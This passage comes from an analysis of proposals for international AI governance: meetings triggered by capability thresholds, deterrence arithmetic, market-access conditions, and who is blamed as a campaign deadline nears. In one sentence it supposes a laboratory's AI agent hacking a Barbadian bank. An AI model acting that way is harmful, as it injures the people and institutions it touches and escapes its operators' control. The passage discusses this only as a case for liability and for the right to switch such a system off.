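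### Calling a meeting as a consequence

The institution that Finland and Norway propose would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". An international body could do this without an army, the power to fine anyone or a market of its own. Calling a meeting takes little effort, so a promise to call one is easy to believe, much as KAIST could believe that foreign professors would turn down its invitations. If an AI crossed a published threshold and the institution did not call a meeting, everyone could see that it had broken its promise. The Beijing scientists and the organisers of the Global Call made no promise that could be checked in this way.

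It is unclear what the meeting will achieve. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can do little to a country that breaks the rules except report it. The agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December because its permanent members were willing to, but Iran went on enriching uranium for years.

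In the earlier example, crossing a line was worth 4 to the company if unpunished and −6 if punished, so the company held back only if the chance of punishment was above 0.4. If every crossing leads to a meeting, deterrence depends largely on the governments there, because the chance that they punish the company must still be above 0.4. Meetings help if they make governments more likely to act, for instance because a minister who has sat through one finds it harder to claim ignorance. They also help if the meeting itself hurts the company, through delay or embarrassing questions. If that lowers the value of crossing by 1, the company holds back once the chance of punishment is above 0.3. Even with that harm included, crossing is still worth 2 if the chance of punishment is one in ten.

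Governments already meet often about AI, but they don't yet have a meeting that must take place at a fixed point and end in a decision. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017, and Altman and Amodei both addressed the Security Council that week.

The choice of trigger affects how long governments have to meet before a company releases a model. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they would have had two days if the trigger had been the company's declaration that the model was Critical for hacking, and almost four weeks if it had been the company's first statement, that it could not rule out the Critical level.

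A company would have a reason to declare late, or never, if it expected its declaration to summon 30 governments. The institution would therefore have to test models itself or rely on testers whom the companies don't choose. The independently verified threshold that AI Safety Connect demands would solve this problem. The threshold would also have to be high enough to keep meetings rare, or ministers would soon start sending deputies.

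If the United States and China don't take part, the other countries can't stop most of the leading developers from training a model, but they can decide what to buy and what to allow on their markets. Two leaders at Bridgetown suggested using those powers. Macron said that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they get access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the right, as a condition of sale, to switch off AI that her government had bought. She also thought that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

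Losing Barbados as a customer wouldn't worry OpenAI, but losing the EU would. If a model couldn't be sold in Europe until the states had met and heard the evidence, the company would lose sales while it waited, whatever the ministers then decided. Nobody has proposed this combination, and Virkkunen's confidence in the AI Act suggests that the Commission sees no need for it.

### Who is getting the blame

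Five weeks before the deadline, journalists mostly blame the United States and China, the two countries that could do most. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the two countries compete for breakthroughs. Berliner Zeitung cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recall that neither country joined earlier central safety initiatives.

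Campaigners are more likely to blame developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, singled out Anthropic, which had been warning about the same danger. Türk complained about the "handful of men" who control AI.

The UN receives little criticism, and the sharpest comes from Guterres. He told Mottley that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for a world in which power is moving from states to a few companies.

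Nobody quoted in these accounts blames CeSIA, The Future Society or the Berkeley centre for setting a deadline they couldn't enforce. That may change in January, but the accounts contain almost nothing about the Global Call, so few people outside the campaign may remember the date. Governments can't be accused of breaking a commitment to the deadline, because none of them accepted it.

The General Assembly passes many of its resolutions in December, so the smaller goal of an invitation to negotiate is still possible, although the reports from Bridgetown mention no draft. An agreement with working enforcement by 31 December would require several governments to reverse their positions at once, and it is hard to see what, short of a disaster, could cause that in five weeks. If neither happens by then, the organisers could use the one sanction they control and publish a list of which governments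 helped and which obstructed. They would first have to say which of their two standards they were applying.
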